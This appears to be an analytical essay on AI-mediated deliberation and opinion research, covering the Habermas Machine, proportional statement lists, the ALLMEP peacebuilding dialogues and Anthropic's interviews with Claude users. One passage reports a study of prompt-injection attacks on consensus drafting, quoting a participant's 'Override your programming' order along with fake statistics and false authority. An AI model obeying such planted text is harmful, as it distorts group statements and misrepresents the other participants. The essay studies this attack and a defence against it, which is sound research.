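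Participants ranked some of the statements themselves, so researchers could easily compare these rankings with the predicted ones and check whether the errors were larger for dissenters, older people or those who wrote very little. Tessler and colleagues wrote in 2026 that such evaluations of subgroups were still needed. They also suggest showing participants the predictions made about them, so that they can correct mistakes before the predictions are used in the simulated election, and having the voting rule account for how uncertain each prediction is.

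*Habermolt* (2026) relies on prediction even more. It argues that AI mediation still requires participants to read, write and come back as the discussion develops, so it has AI representatives deliberate on their behalf. This would help people with little time, but a representative that misunderstood someone could misrepresent them throughout the discussion, and the person would not be there to object.

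### The drafting model's own leanings

A drafting model biased towards one side could pull thousands of separate groups in the same direction. Tessler and colleagues looked for this effect in a 2023 virtual citizens' assembly, in which 200 people chosen to reflect the UK population discussed the same nine questions in small groups over three weeks. Opinions moved noticeably on six of the questions.

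| Position | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Reduce the number of people in prison | 60% agree | 75% agree |
| Make it easier for asylum seekers to enter the UK | 39% agree | 51% agree |
| Encourage national pride | 42% agree | 57% agree |
| Raise the minimum wage | 77% agree | 85% agree |
| Reach net zero | 75% agree | 80% agree |
| Free universal childcare from birth | 33% oppose | 41% oppose |

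The evidence is strongest for the first two changes and weaker for the next three, and the shift on childcare could easily be due to chance. Opinion on Brexit didn't move. Most of the changes are toward views usually associated with the left, but those on national pride and childcare are not, so a simple left-wing slant doesn't explain the pattern well.

The researchers then tested whether people moved more towards a position when the machine's statements leaned that way. The estimated effect was 0.11 (standard error 0.07), which is not statistically significant. But the 95% confidence interval runs from about −0.03 to 0.25, so the data are also compatible with an effect twice as large as the estimate. The assembly also had no comparison groups that discussed the nine questions without AI, so its results can't show whether people would have made the same changes without it.

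Later studies suggest that the choice of model can matter. *A Multifaceted Analysis of Social Biases in Large Language Models* (2025) had Qwen, DeepSeek, Gemini and GPT models write neutral summaries of centrist news reports on 1,018 political events. It measured how close each summary was to left-leaning and right-leaning reports of the same event, and this closeness differed significantly between models. News summaries are not group statements, though, and similarity in wording is only a rough measure of political slant.

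A model's answers to a political questionnaire may also be a poor guide to its behaviour. In *Progressive in Principle, Centrist in Practice*, Barmettler (2026) gave 66 models a Swiss questionnaire of 75 policy questions, and they agreed more with left-wing politicians than with right-wing ones. But the pattern changed when nine leading models voted on 48 real Swiss referendums. Two of them voted no on 83% to 94% of the proposals, whether progressive or conservative. A drafting model with this aversion to change might favour the mother if the question were whether to introduce AI in schools, but work against her if it were whether to remove AI that schools already used.

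Small slants could also build up. *AI-Mediated Communication Can Steer Collective Opinion* (2026) models AI as altering the messages people send one another, whereas earlier work treated it as a separate participant with fixed opinions. The same concern applies to merging group statements in stages, because a model that slightly tilts each table's statement could tilt the merged text again.

A direct test would be to give several models the same five opinions and ask readers to place each model's statement on a political scale without knowing which model wrote it. Differences between the models would show that a statement's political position depends partly on which model the organizer chose.

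### Exaggerating to gain influence

Participants might also distort the group statement deliberately. An earlier version of the system combined scores for how much each person liked a statement, and Tessler and colleagues note that such a rule can reward people who overstate their preferences. Suppose five people rate two statements from 1 to 7, one for gradual introduction and one for delay. Four people give gradual introduction a 6 and delay a 5, while the fifth person's honest ratings are 4 and 5. Gradual introduction wins by 28 points to 25. If the fifth person instead reports 1 and 7, delay wins by 27 to 25.

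Rankings prevent this trick. The mother can rank delay first, but she can't rank it any higher than that, so it still loses four to one. People can still sometimes gain from submitting a false order when there are three or more options. Participants could also influence the Habermas Machine by exaggerating in what they write, because it drafts its candidate statements from their writing. If those statements really are weighted averages of people's positions, someone who writes as though she held a more extreme view will pull the average her way. The extra weight that critics received after revision might also reward loud complaints.

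No published experiment seems to have asked people to exaggerate and measured how much the group statement changed. The nearest evidence is *Social Dynamics as Critical Vulnerabilities that Undermine Objective Decision-Making in LLM Collectives* (2026), which found that longer arguments and more rhetorical ones swayed AI agents making decisions for a group, and made those decisions worse. No humans took part, and the tasks had objectively right answers, which most political questions don't.

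*Large Language Models and Augmented Democracy* tests a cruder attack using opinions from the 2023 UK experiments. In one example, five people give opinions on whether Scotland should leave the UK, and one of them writes "Override your programming" and orders the model to explain why leaving is beneficial. Other attacks used invented statistics, false expert authority, emotional appeals or the claim that agreement was impossible. Ordinary language models were widely vulnerable, especially when opinion was closely divided and when the attack read like a rational instruction. Attacks pushing towards positions like those in conservative, pro-union manifestos succeeded more often than attacks pushing towards those of the pro-independence left, which a general left-wing leaning in the models would not obviously predict.

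The thesis also tested a defence that flags suspicious text, turns each opinion into a structured record and trains the model to respect the majority. This substantially reduced the number of statements that took the wrong side. But training the model to respect the majority doesn't necessarily protect dissenters, and the filter might flag an angry but sincere comment as an attack.

The attacks in the thesis targeted general models that write a single statement, without the Habermas Machine's simulated election. The election might protect against such attacks, because the other four participants' predicted rankings should count against a hijacked candidate statement. But all 16 candidates come from a model given the same five texts, so an attack could affect every candidate and leave the election no unaffected one to choose.

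### Several statements instead of one

Some disagreements have no common position worth stating. In *Generative Social Choice*, Fish, Gölz and colleagues (2023) propose returning a short list of statements that each express a complete point of view, with views represented in proportion to how many people hold them. Their method has a mathematical guarantee called balanced justified representation.

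Suppose five statements must represent 100 people. The method matches each statement with 20 people, and each person would rate their matched statement from 0 to 6. The method guarantees that if a group of at least 20 people (100 divided by five) would all give some possible statement at least a certain rating, then at least one of them is matched with a statement they would rate at least that highly.

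Suppose 20 of the 100 are parents who agree with the mother in Porto. All 20 would give a 6 to "No AI in class until pupils can write a text on their own." If the list consists of five ways to introduce AI and the parents rate them all at 2 or below, they have a valid complaint. Their complaint would still be valid if the list added "Schools should introduce AI carefully" and they rated it 3, because the list could have included a statement they would all rate 6.

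The procedure that provides the guarantee has five rounds. Each round selects the statement with the highest 20th-best rating among the people still unmatched, then matches it with the 20 of them who rate it highest and sets them aside. The parents' statement has a 20th-best rating of 6. "Decisions should put children's learning first", which all 100 people might rate 3, has a 20th-best rating of 3. The procedure therefore ranks the parents' statement above the vague one, even though the vague one would win if the goal were to find the least disliked text. If a pro-AI statement also has a 20th-best rating of 6 and is selected first, it is matched with 20 of its own supporters, and the parents are still available for a later round.

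The formal guarantee is weaker than "every group of 20 gets its own statement". It would still hold if a matching satisfied just one of the 20 parents, because the other 19 would be too small a group to be covered, though the procedure itself would match all 20 with their statement in this example. A group of 12 is not entitled to anything, and a view held by 4% of people would need a list of 25 statements to be sure of a place. A single statement also has to suit all 20 people, so it is not enough for them to oppose AI for 20 different reasons.

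The guarantee also assumes that software can perfectly predict how people would rate any statement and always find the best one. Fish and colleagues tested how close GPT-4o came, using 100 Americans' detailed answers about abortion policy. Its predictions were off by an average of 0.93 points on a scale from 0 to 6. When two real ratings differed, it put them in the right order 87% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. The model had trouble identifying which people might agree with one another, so the researchers used clustering software for most of that step and used the model to write the statements.

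In August 2024 the researchers used the 100 answers to produce five statements about abortion policy, then recruited another 100 Americans to rate them. They matched each person with one statement, and 84 said that theirs captured their view "excellently" or "exceptionally". Only one person rated the match below "well". This is a strong result on a divisive subject, but it isn't directly comparable with the Habermas Machine's ratings, because matching people with one of five statements is much easier than finding a single statement for all of them. Like the DeepMind experiments, the trial took place in only one country.

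Fish and colleagues deliberately made each statement express a whole point of view. They found that if several partial statements could together represent a person, the list would tend to fill up with vague, inoffensive sentences. *Generative Social Choice* (2025), a successor with the same main title, illustrates why balanced matching also matters with a list containing one statement for a position and one against. A weaker rule would accept this list even if far more people held one view than the other, and readers would think the public was evenly split. The successor requires each opinion's share of the space to match its share of the participants.

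A list of statements doesn't settle what a school board should do, though. For cases that need a single text, *Finding Common Ground in a Sea of Alternatives* (Chooi, Gölz and colleagues, 2026) uses a rule called the proportional veto core. Roughly, a fifth of the participants can block a statement if all of them prefer more than four-fifths of the possible alternatives to it. The 20 parents could therefore block a statement they considered among the worst available, but they couldn't impose their own. *Generating Fair Consensus Statements with Social Choice on Token-Level MDPs* (2025) applies a similar protection for groups as the model chooses each word. Chooi and colleagues tested their method on synthetic preferences, so it is not yet known whether real dissenters would find its statements more acceptable.

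## Whether a final vote by participants corrects the errors

Participants in the Habermas Machine experiments rated the finished statements. Some organizers treat such a vote as protection against all earlier mistakes. They argue that it matters little whether software mistranslated a comment or drafted a biased sentence, because participants read the final text and can reject it. Counting the votes takes only arithmetic, so AI can't introduce a new error at the end.

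A final vote works well against invented agreement. If software turned the Porto mother's objection into "Parents welcome AI in class", she and the other objectors could vote the statement down. The vote works less well if the statements never mention her concern, or if the Portuguese version differs from the English one.

Konya and colleagues relied on a final vote by participants in their dialogues with Israeli and Palestinian peacebuilders. They assumed that every AI tool they used would make mistakes, and planned to catch these through human review and the vote.

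### Three separate rounds and a joint one

The Alliance for Middle East Peace (ALLMEP), a network of peacebuilding groups, held the dialogues with the researchers in 2024, during the war in Gaza. The first three rounds each involved one group: Israeli Jews, then Palestinians from the West Bank and Gaza, then Palestinian citizens of Israel. The organizers treated the third group as a separate side because its members may not fully identify with either of the others. Israeli Jews went first because they held more power and the first group had to take part before seeing any goodwill from the other sides. About 70, 28 and 13 people took part in these rounds, and about 138 in the joint round that followed.

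The separate rounds were meant to build trust. Participants described their values, their hopes and their "red lines", which were things they would not do or would not accept from the other side. Palestinians from the West Bank and Gaza said Israelis would cross a red line by calling for forced displacement. Israeli Jews had already said they would not talk of deporting Palestinians. The organizers shared results like these with all sides before the joint round.

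In every round, the researchers selected comments partly by max-min agreement, GPT-4 models condensed them into a few statements, and native speakers corrected the drafts before the final vote. Drafting took hours, while negotiating such texts between the sides can take months.

The joint round took place in Hebrew, Palestinian Arabic and English. Google Translate translated each comment live, and participants voted on translations that nobody had checked. Experts had compared only sample translations beforehand, to choose the best service. The organizers told participants about the machine translation and asked them to write clearly and concisely. One participant still doubted that they had expressed everything clearly, and partly blamed the time limit and the translation.

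Representatives of all sides also jointly reviewed the questions and messages before participants saw them, the statements before the final vote, and the results afterwards.

### The language of the prompts

Earlier versions of the drafting process used only English, so the researchers had to decide whether to instruct the model in English or in the participants' language. They translated the prompts and examples into Hebrew and Arabic, tried different combinations, and showed the resulting statements to native speakers who did not know which combination had produced each set. In every case, the reviewers judged that the statements made with prompts and examples in their own language best reflected the content, culture and language of the original comments.

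This is weak evidence for a general rule. Konya and colleagues call the tests "micro-experiments" and do not report how many reviewers or comparisons they involved. The result also applied only to the separate rounds. The researchers ran similar tests for the joint round but did not report the results. The published prompts for that round are in English and ask the model to write each statement in all three languages.

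Newer studies of other tasks found no consistent advantage for native-language prompts. *What Majority Labels Hide* (2026) tested models on detecting sexism in Arabic dialects. English prompts did better than Arabic ones in 34 of 40 comparisons when the model gave a single verdict, but in only 13 of 40 when it estimated how human annotators would divide. In *The Role of Prompt Language and Translation-Theory-Driven Prompts in Large Language Models* (2026), translations from Spanish into Chinese had an average quality score of 8.33 with English or Spanish prompts and 8.20 with Chinese ones. Drafting a political statement differs from both tasks, so an organizer would do better to repeat the blind comparison than to rely on its earlier result.

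### What the peacebuilders approved

In the final vote, participants rated each statement on a five-point scale and ranked the statements. The table gives the share who agreed or strongly agreed in whichever of the three groups agreed least.

| Statement | Max-min agreement |
|---|---|
| **To world leaders** | |
| An immediate ceasefire and release of all hostages | 92% |
| Recognize both sides' trauma | 93% |
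| Create an international fund for a comprehensive solution | 93% |
| Include civil society in peacebuilding discussions | 94% |
| Create a global coalition to help rebuild Gaza | 90% |
| **To residents of the region** | |
| Condemn violence and promote human dignity | 93% |
| Demand the end of occupation and settlement expansion | 92% |
| Pressure governments to end hostilities and negotiate peace | 84% |
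| Recognize both peoples' right of self-determination | 96% |
| Create a regional coalition against violence and extremism | 92% |

All five demands to world leaders won at least 90% support in every group. Konya and colleagues note that citizens' assemblies' recommendations on less tense subjects typically get 60% to 95% support overall.

Far fewer people voted than had joined the discussion. Only 71 voted on all ten statements: 50 Israeli Jews, 14 Palestinians from the West Bank and Gaza, and seven Palestinian citizens of Israel. In the group of seven, one dissenter would lower agreement to 86%, and nine of the ten statements scored 90% or more, so all seven must have agreed with each of those nine. But seven people are a small basis for a percentage. Even if only 65% of a much larger group agreed with a statement, seven people chosen at random from it would all agree about one time in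 20.

The drop in numbers also matters because those who left may have been dissatisfied. In the joint dialogue, 109 Israeli Jews answered the same open question, more than twice as many as completed the vote. Participation was anonymous, so the researchers could not check how the voters differed from those who dropped out.

The 84% support for pressuring governments almost certainly comes from the Israeli Jews, because it equals 42 votes out of 50 and no number of votes among seven or 14 people gives that percentage. These participants already worked for peace. Tel Aviv University's *Peace Index* (2026) found that 29% of Jewish Israelis supported negotiations with the Palestinian Authority in July 2026. The questions differ and the surveys are two years apart, but the gap is a reason not to treat the peacebuilders' vote as public opinion.

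Konya and colleagues call their project a case study, say they could not run controlled trials during an active peace effort, and list the self-selected participants as one of its limitations. According to ALLMEP's *AI Pulse* web page, the network held another dialogue in June 2025 with about 500 Israeli and Palestinian civil society leaders, and has since surveyed representative samples of both publics. ALLMEP describes dialogues between the two publics as a future aim, so the full process remains untested on people who do not already want to talk to the other side.

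### Voting on different texts

A vote confirms that people approve of what they read. In a multilingual vote, they may have read different things.

Suppose 100 parents vote on the statement "Schools must keep AI out of class until pupils can write on their own." Fifty read it in English, 30 in Spanish and 20 in Portuguese. The Portuguese translation says only that schools should take care that pupils learn to write.

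| Group | People | Agree with the text they read | Would agree with a faithful translation |
|---|---|---|---|
| English | 50 | 90% | 90% |
| Spanish | 30 | 90% | 90% |
| Portuguese | 20 | 85% | 60% |
| Everyone together | 100 | 89% | 84% |
| Max-min agreement | | 85% | 60% |

With a faithful translation, five fewer people would agree, and overall support would fall only from 89% to 84%. A report that gave only the overall figure would seem nearly right, even though support among Portuguese speakers had fallen by 25 points. Max-min agreement would fall by the full 25 points, because a large group cannot outweigh a small one in that measure.

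But max-min agreement on the votes actually cast is 85%, which looks like broad support. Only someone who compared the translations, or asked the Portuguese speakers about the faithful wording, would discover the mistranslation.

Choosing statements by their lowest level of support in any group can favour mistranslated ones. Suppose the organizers publish only statements with at least 80% support in every group. A mistranslation can lift a statement over that threshold by making it easier to accept, or push it below by making it harsher. Even if both kinds of error are equally common, the published statements will tend to be those that errors made more agreeable.

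The peacebuilders' statements also differ in wording across languages, although native speakers had reviewed them. In the English and Arabic versions, residents must "demand" an end to the occupation, while in the Hebrew they must "call for" it (*likro le-*). The proposed international fund is for a "comprehensive" solution in English, a "long-term" one in Hebrew and a "comprehensive long-term" one in Arabic. The English and Arabic statements condemn violence, while the Hebrew rejects "every form of violence", which leaves less room for exceptions.

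These differences are small, and translators may have chosen some of them because they sounded more natural. Nothing suggests that they changed the outcome. But we can't infer from the 92% support for ending the occupation how many Hebrew readers would have agreed to "demand" it. Publishing all three versions at least lets bilingual readers notice the difference.

Wording can also remain ambiguous after a vote held in one language. One of the Israeli Jews' top red lines was "the justification for the attack on October 7". Participants had approved this wording, but when a small group of Israeli and Palestinian facilitators and stakeholders discussed the results, some worried that this red line would stop people from talking about why the attack had happened. The group agreed that "justification" meant claiming that the attack was morally right, and that explaining its causes was acceptable.

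### Comments that never reach the ballot

A final vote can correct the error when software overestimates a comment's support, because a statement based on that comment will do badly with real voters. But if the software underestimates the support, the comment may never become a statement that participants can vote on.

The risk is considerable because platforms infer so many votes. *Toward Collective-Centric Evaluation of Preference Inference for Participatory Democracy* (Lequeu, Hafid and colleagues, 2026) compares several inference methods on consultations from three platforms. In the three consultations from Remesh, which also hosted the peacebuilders' dialogues, participants had voted to agree or disagree on only about 2% of the possible participant-comment pairs, so about 98% of a completed table of votes would be inferred.

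The researchers hid some of the real votes, had each method predict them, and compared the resulting approval rates with the real ones within groups defined by characteristics such as age or politics. Even the best method was wrong by an average of 21.7 percentage points in the group with the largest error for each comment. Accuracy on individual votes was a poor guide to how well a method preserved approval rates. A version of Remesh's published method offered the best overall compromise, but no method met the researchers' standard.

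The figure of 21.7 points probably overstates the problem. Two of the three consultations with data on participants' backgrounds came from Remesh, and their comments had received only about six votes each. With so few votes, a group's "true" approval rate may rest on one or two people, and picking the group with the largest error also selects for chance differences. Remesh also asks people to choose between pairs of comments, but the test left out those choices. Still, max-min agreement depends on the kind of group estimate that is difficult to make with these methods. *AI and the Future of Digital Public Squares* (2024) adds that researchers still need a way to calculate a margin of error for results that include inferred votes.

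Even moderate errors can exclude good comments. Suppose a comment really has 80% support in each of three groups, and the organizers keep only comments with estimated support of at least 75% in every group. If the estimates have independent, bell-shaped errors with a standard deviation of 10 points, each group's estimate meets the threshold about 69% of the time. All three meet it only about 33% of the time, so about two-thirds of such comments would be excluded.

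Konya and colleagues foresaw this problem and added a second way for a comment to qualify. They used the algorithm behind Community Notes, the feature on the social network X that lets users add context to posts, to estimate how much of a comment's support was independent of voters' side in the main dispute. A comment with enough independent support could be selected even if its estimated support in one subgroup was low. This should reduce the losses, but they did not report how many comments it saved.

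Readers can't check what was lost in the dialogues, because the researchers published only selected results to avoid inflaming the conflict. Ending the occupation won at least 92% support in every group as a message to residents, but it is not among the five demands to world leaders. Participants may not have suggested it when asked about world leaders, or it may have been dropped during selection or drafting. The vote on the five demands doesn't show which of these happened.

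An approval vote also reveals little about participants' priorities. According to ALLMEP's *AI PULSE Phase I summary* (2024), Jewish Israelis emphasized relationships and trauma more, while Palestinians put more emphasis on justice, self-determination and ending the occupation. Two groups can both give a list 90% approval but consider different items essential.

Making people choose brings out more disagreement. When the organizers asked which peace strategy should come first, 53% chose putting public pressure on leaders and 42% chose building support among ordinary people. The rankings of the demands to world leaders showed a clear favourite, the ceasefire and release of hostages, but the order of the others depended on the counting rule, which somebody has to choose even when no AI is involved. Recognizing both sides' trauma came second when the researchers repeatedly eliminated the statement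 with the fewest first places, and last when they gave one point for a first place, half a point for a second, a third of a point for a third, and so on.

### Review and the chance to add statements

Defenders of the process can reply that the vote was only the last of several checks. Representatives of each side had already approved the questions and draft statements, and native speakers had compared the drafts with participants' comments. An ALLMEP leader told the researchers that without the process, "our conversations would be smaller and fragmented." A few differences between translations are a small drawback compared with having no joint dialogue in the middle of a war.

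The joint reviews answer part of the objection, because a Palestinian reviewer can notice a loaded word that an Israeli drafter missed, and vice versa. But the native speakers compared each draft with the comments that had already been selected, so they could not catch a comment the software had wrongly rejected. The process facilitators also chose the expert reviewers, who were ALLMEP staff and two academics. These reviewers knew the subject well, but the person who suggested an idea is the most likely to notice that it is missing.

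Letting participants add statements would address this more directly. In *Habermolt*, where AI representatives deliberate for people, a representative can read all the opinions and propose a statement if it judges that an important position is missing. All the representatives then rank the proposals. This removes the reliance on a single drafting model, but the AI representative decides whether something is missing. A statement that most of the others rank low still loses, though participants can see that it was among the options.

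Konya and colleagues suggest adding a round of critiques before the final vote, like the one in the Habermas Machine. But some participants already found the live sessions too fast, and participation fell by about half between the joint discussion and the vote. If an extra round halved it again, about 35 people would vote on the improved statements, perhaps only three or four of them Palestinian citizens of Israel.

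A simpler option is to add an open question to the ballot: "What important point is missing?" With 71 voters, people who read all three languages could go through every answer without software. If several voters named the same omission, the organizers could publish it beside the approved statements or hold a separate vote on it.

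## What worldwide studies of AI attitudes can claim across languages

The Israeli and Palestinian peacebuilders had to produce texts that every side could accept. Worldwide studies of attitudes to AI compare groups instead, so an error that affects one language can look like a difference of opinion between regions. Two such studies are a series of online dialogues and Anthropic's interviews with 80,508 Claude users. Their organizers want the results to inform how companies build AI.

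### A thousand people from 70 countries

Each round of the Collective Intelligence Project's *Global Dialogues* includes about 1,000 people from over 70 countries, with questions in seven languages. Prolific recruits the participants and collects their demographic details. Remesh hosts the discussion, which lasts 15 to 60 minutes, and translates answers live so that speakers of other languages can vote on them.

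That is an average of 14 people per country. Even in a simple random sample, 14 people give a margin of error of about ±26 percentage points on a yes-or-no question. If the seven language groups were equal in size, each would have about 143 people and a margin of about ±8 points. A difference between two groups would have to exceed about 12 points to be statistically significant. Real groups are unequal, so estimates for the smallest are less certain. Someone whose first language isn't among the seven has to answer in another language or not take part.

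Results about individual answers are even less certain. Suppose 1,000 people each write one answer and vote on 20 others. They cast 20,000 of about a million possible votes, or 2%, roughly the share in the Remesh consultations that Lequeu and colleagues examined. Each answer gets 20 real votes on average, about three from each language group, and Remesh infers the rest. A finding that speakers of one language liked a particular answer would therefore rest mostly on statistical estimates, and the three real votes would depend on a live translation.

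The organizers repeat some benchmark questions in every round to track how AI affects people over time. A poor translation distorts these trends less than it distorts comparisons between languages, because the error should stay much the same from round to round if the organizers keep the same wording.

AI companies, governments and civil society groups can submit questions, help design a dialogue about a particular decision, or promise in advance to take the results into account. OpenAI, Anthropic and the UK's AI safety institute made such promises for the project's earlier assemblies in 2023 and 2024. The Collective Intelligence Project also wants others to use the data to build tests of AI models. A company that saw only its model's score on such a test couldn't detect a translation error in the answers used to build the test.

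### Claude as interviewer, coder and selector of quotes

Anthropic's study had far more participants. Over one week in December 2025, Anthropic invited everyone with a Claude.ai account to an interview with a version of Claude. People in 159 countries took part, in 70 languages. Claude asked a set list of questions, such as what AI would do for them if they could wave a magic wand, and adapted its follow-up questions to their replies.

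Claude then classified each interview by the person's main wish, concerns, occupation and overall attitude to AI, and by whether AI had already helped. It also picked out representative quotes. A small team of researchers analysed the results, and people reviewed the quotes before publication. The review Anthropic describes was meant to remove identifying details, not to check whether each quote represented the interview fairly.

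When one model does all these jobs, a mistake in one can carry over to the next. For example, the father in Porto wrote *Era só o que faltava!* ("That's all we need!") about chatbots in the classroom. If Claude took this for enthusiasm, it might ask what he was looking forward to, rate the interview as positive and select a hopeful-sounding quote. In an interview, unlike in a written comment, he can correct Claude when the next question makes no sense, but he can't correct the classifier because it reads the transcript afterwards.

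Anthropic's main article gives no accuracy figures for the classifiers, overall or by language, and puts the details of its methods and limitations in an appendix. Anthropic's later analysis of the same interviews, *What 81,000 people told us about the economics of AI* (2026), acknowledges that Claude may have got some people's occupations, career stages and other characteristics wrong, because it had to infer them from answers to questions about other things. The measures also depend on what people happened to mention, and the analysis recommends confirming its findings with surveys that ask about these topics directly.

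Counting mentions is a particular problem for comparisons between languages, because someone typing in a second language may write less and so mention fewer worries. In Sub-Saharan Africa, 18% of respondents voiced no concern about AI, compared with 8% in North America. Respondents in Sub-Saharan Africa may be less worried, but shorter answers would have the same effect, and so would a classifier that was worse at recognizing worries in some languages. Comparing interviews of similar length would help to rule out shorter answers as the cause.

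The day after publication, Anthropic narrowed its claim that "Globally, 67% of people view AI positively" to a statement about the people it had interviewed.

### Who took part in each region

Claude rated each interviewee's attitude to AI from 1 to 7, and Anthropic counted 5 or above as positive. Anthropic reports that 67% of interviewees were positive and 33% were negative. Because these add up to 100%, the negative group apparently includes people who scored a neutral 4, so "not positive" would be a more accurate label for it.

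| Region | Interviews (rounded) | "Negative" about AI | Concerned about jobs and the economy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Western Europe | 15,000 | 35.6% | 22.5% |
| Oceania | 2,000 | 35.5% | 24.3% |
| North America | 23,000 | 34.5% | 24.6% |
| East Asia | 10,000 | 34.5% | 21.9% |
| Southern and Eastern Europe | 9,000 | 34.0% | 22.1% |
| Central Asia | 0 | 31.1% | 15.9% |
| South Asia | 5,000 | 30.8% | 21.5% |
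| North Africa | 1,000 | 30.6% | 18.2% |
| Middle East | 2,000 | 29.2% | 19.9% |
| Southeast Asia | 3,000 | 28.3% | 19.3% |
| Latin America and Caribbean | 8,000 | 26.3% | 18.5% |
| Sub-Saharan Africa | 2,000 | 24.2% | 18.2% |

The gap between Western Europe and Sub-Saharan Africa is 11.4 points, about 11 times its standard error, so chance does not explain it. Some other results are less certain because their samples are small. Central Asia's sample rounds to zero when given in thousands, which probably means fewer than 500 people. If so, the margin of error on the 17% there who voiced no concern is at least ±3 points.

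Differences in who took part could explain much of the gap. Everyone interviewed was an active Claude user. Where few people use Claude, those who do may be unusually keen on new technology, while more of the users in Western Europe may use it only because their job requires it. Anthropic acknowledges that its users are probably early adopters. It also suggests that people in emerging economies tend to see new technology as a way to get ahead, and that losing a job to AI feels abstract where AI hasn't yet reached most workplaces.

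Concern about jobs and the economy was the strongest predictor of attitudes, but regional differences in that concern can't account for most of the 11.4-point gap. The concern was 4.3 points more common in Western Europe than in Sub-Saharan Africa. Even if it always turned a positive person negative, that difference would explain at most 4.3 of the 11.4 points.

Reweighting the regions would change little. North America supplied more than ten times as many interviews as Sub-Saharan Africa, yet counting all 12 regions equally lowers the worldwide negative share only from 33% to 31%. Reweighting also cannot add the opinions of people who don't use Claude, including those who avoid AI because they object to it.

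### The interviewer may behave differently in each language

The interviewer may also have drawn different answers from people with similar opinions. In a pilot of the interviewer with 1,250 professionals, researchers gave Claude their goals, their hypotheses about each group and advice on good interviewing (Anthropic, 2025). Claude drafted a plan, the researchers edited it, and Claude then interviewed each person for 10 to 15 minutes. Anthropic published all the pilot transcripts, so outsiders can check its analysis against what people said.

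Cotter, De and Kumar (2026) point out in *Qualitative Researchers Point Out The Limitations of AI's Contributions* that Anthropic did not specify the prompts or hypotheses behind the follow-up questions in its worldwide study. They add that lacking a life history does not make an AI interviewer neutral, because the model can reflect the worldviews in its training data and those of its developers. They object more broadly that good interviews depend on shared human experience, which an AI lacks. That objection applies in every country, whereas a comparison between regions is at risk mainly if the interviewer's behaviour varies with the language.

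There is evidence that the values Claude expresses vary with the language of the conversation. Anthropic's *Claude’s values across models and languages* (July 2026) sampled 309,815 conversations in 20 languages in which users had asked for something subjective. Claude labelled which of 339 values its own replies expressed, and the researchers reduced these to four scales, such as warmth against rigour. After adjusting for the task, the topic and the values the user expressed, they found that Claude was warmest in Hindi and Arabic, where it more often affirmed people's ideas, and most rigorous in English and Russian, where it more often challenged assumptions and asked for evidence. It also went into more depth in English and was briefer in Arabic.

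Suppose a teacher says that AI will transform her school. In Hindi, Claude might reply that this is an inspiring vision and ask her to say more. In Russian, it might ask what makes her think so. The Russian question gives her more reason to mention problems, so her interview in Russian could score lower even if her opinion were the same.

This evidence has limits. The researchers studied newer versions of Claude in ordinary conversations, while the interviewer had a set list of questions and detailed instructions, which may have made the interviewer more consistent. The four scales also capture only 15% of the variation in the values Claude expressed.

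The pattern also doesn't fit the largest regional gap well. Many people in Sub-Saharan Africa probably did the interview in English, in which Claude tends to be rigorous and cautious, yet the region had the lowest share of negative attitudes. A warmer interviewer more plausibly explains part of South Asia's result, which was only about two points below the worldwide average.

Comparing countries that share a language would separate some of these effects. Anthropic could compare English interviews from Nigeria and Britain, French interviews from Cameroon and France, and Portuguese interviews from Brazil and Portugal. If the African and Latin American respondents were more positive in all three pairs, differences between languages could not explain it. The classifier might still misread words like *propinas*, which means different things in Portugal and Brazil.

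### How large a coding error would have to be

The third possible source of a regional difference is the classifier. To create the whole gap, it would have to make many more mistakes in one direction in one region than in the other. If attitudes were really the same in Western Europe and Sub-Saharan Africa, the errors needed to produce the published figures would depend on the true share of negative attitudes.

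| True negative share in both regions | Negative African interviews that Claude would have to code as positive | Positive Western European interviews that Claude would have to code as negative |
|---|---|---|
| 35.6% | 32% | None |
| 29.9% | 19% | 8% |
| 24.2% | None | 15% |

In the last row, for example, 75.8% of Western Europeans are actually positive. Claude has to put 15% of them in the negative group by mistake to lower the positive share by 11.4 points. All three rows assume that Claude makes no mistakes in the opposite direction. Any such mistakes would cancel some of the others, so the necessary error rate would be higher.

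The classifier's errors would also have to come from the language, and some people in both regions presumably used English. If half of the Western Europeans used English, and Claude coded their interviews correctly, the error rate in the last row would have to be 30% among the other half. Anthropic's article reports attitudes by region and country but not by language, so readers can't make this adjustment with real figures.

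Errors this large seem unlikely. The models that Najera and colleagues tested rarely confused support with opposition. The major languages of Western Europe are also among those that models handle best, so simple misreading probably doesn't explain the region's high negative share.

Rating someone's overall attitude is harder than telling support from opposition, though, because many people have mixed feelings. Such a person counts as negative if Claude gives them a 4 and positive if it gives them a 5. Suppose 30% of the interviews in each region are on this borderline. If Claude gave a 4 to 70% of the borderline interviews from Western Europe but only 32% of those from Africa, this alone would produce the 11.4-point gap. A classifier that took a German's reserved tone for indifference and a Nigerian's friendly tone for approval would produce a difference in this direction, but the difference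 would have to be very large to explain the whole gap.

Mistakes that are equally common everywhere would make the measured gap smaller than the true one. If Claude miscoded 5% of positive and 5% of negative interviews in both regions, the true gap would be 12.7 points.

Smaller regional differences are much less reliable. The share of negative interviews is 1.6 points higher in Western Europe than in Southern and Eastern Europe. With samples this large, the difference is statistically significant, but Claude could have created it by misreading about one in 40 positive Western European interviews as negative.

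A coding error can also hide a real difference. North America and East Asia both have a negative share of 34.5%. If East Asians were really as positive as Southeast Asians, Claude could have hidden this by coding about 9% of their positive interviews as neutral, perhaps because it mistook modest phrasing in Japanese or Korean for a lack of enthusiasm. Anthropic's figures therefore support the claim that its users in Sub-Saharan Africa expressed more positive attitudes than those in Western Europe, but not a precise ranking of regions.

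### One main wish per person

The most common main wish was "professional excellence", at 18.8%, followed by "personal transformation" at 13.7% and "life management" at 13.5%.

Claude assigned each interview only one main wish, so one wish's share can rise only if another's falls. Learning was the main wish of 8.4% of respondents, but 33% talked about learning when Claude looked for benefits discussed anywhere in the interview. "Time freedom" was the main wish of 11.1%, while half of all respondents raised saving time as a benefit. These figures measure different things, since someone can value saved time without wanting it most. But a company that saw only the list of main wishes might think that few of its users cared about learning.

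Asking people to choose one wish can be a good way to learn their priorities, but here Claude chose for them, and its choice depended partly on how far it had pressed them. Many people began by talking about productivity. When Claude asked what they hoped this would make possible, some said they wanted more time with their families. One Colombian office worker said AI had let them cook with their mother instead of finishing tasks. If Claude asks fewer probing questions in Arabic than in English, more Arabic speakers will remain classified under "professional excellence", even if both groups want the same things.

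When a person has two equally strong wishes, the one Claude picks as the main wish can also depend on the language. Suppose 40% of people in each of two countries want financial independence and time with their families equally. Claude picks financial independence in 60% of these interviews in one language and 40% in the other. It would then record financial independence as the main wish of 24% of people in the first country and 16% in the second. If Claude could assign two labels, the figure would be 40% in both.

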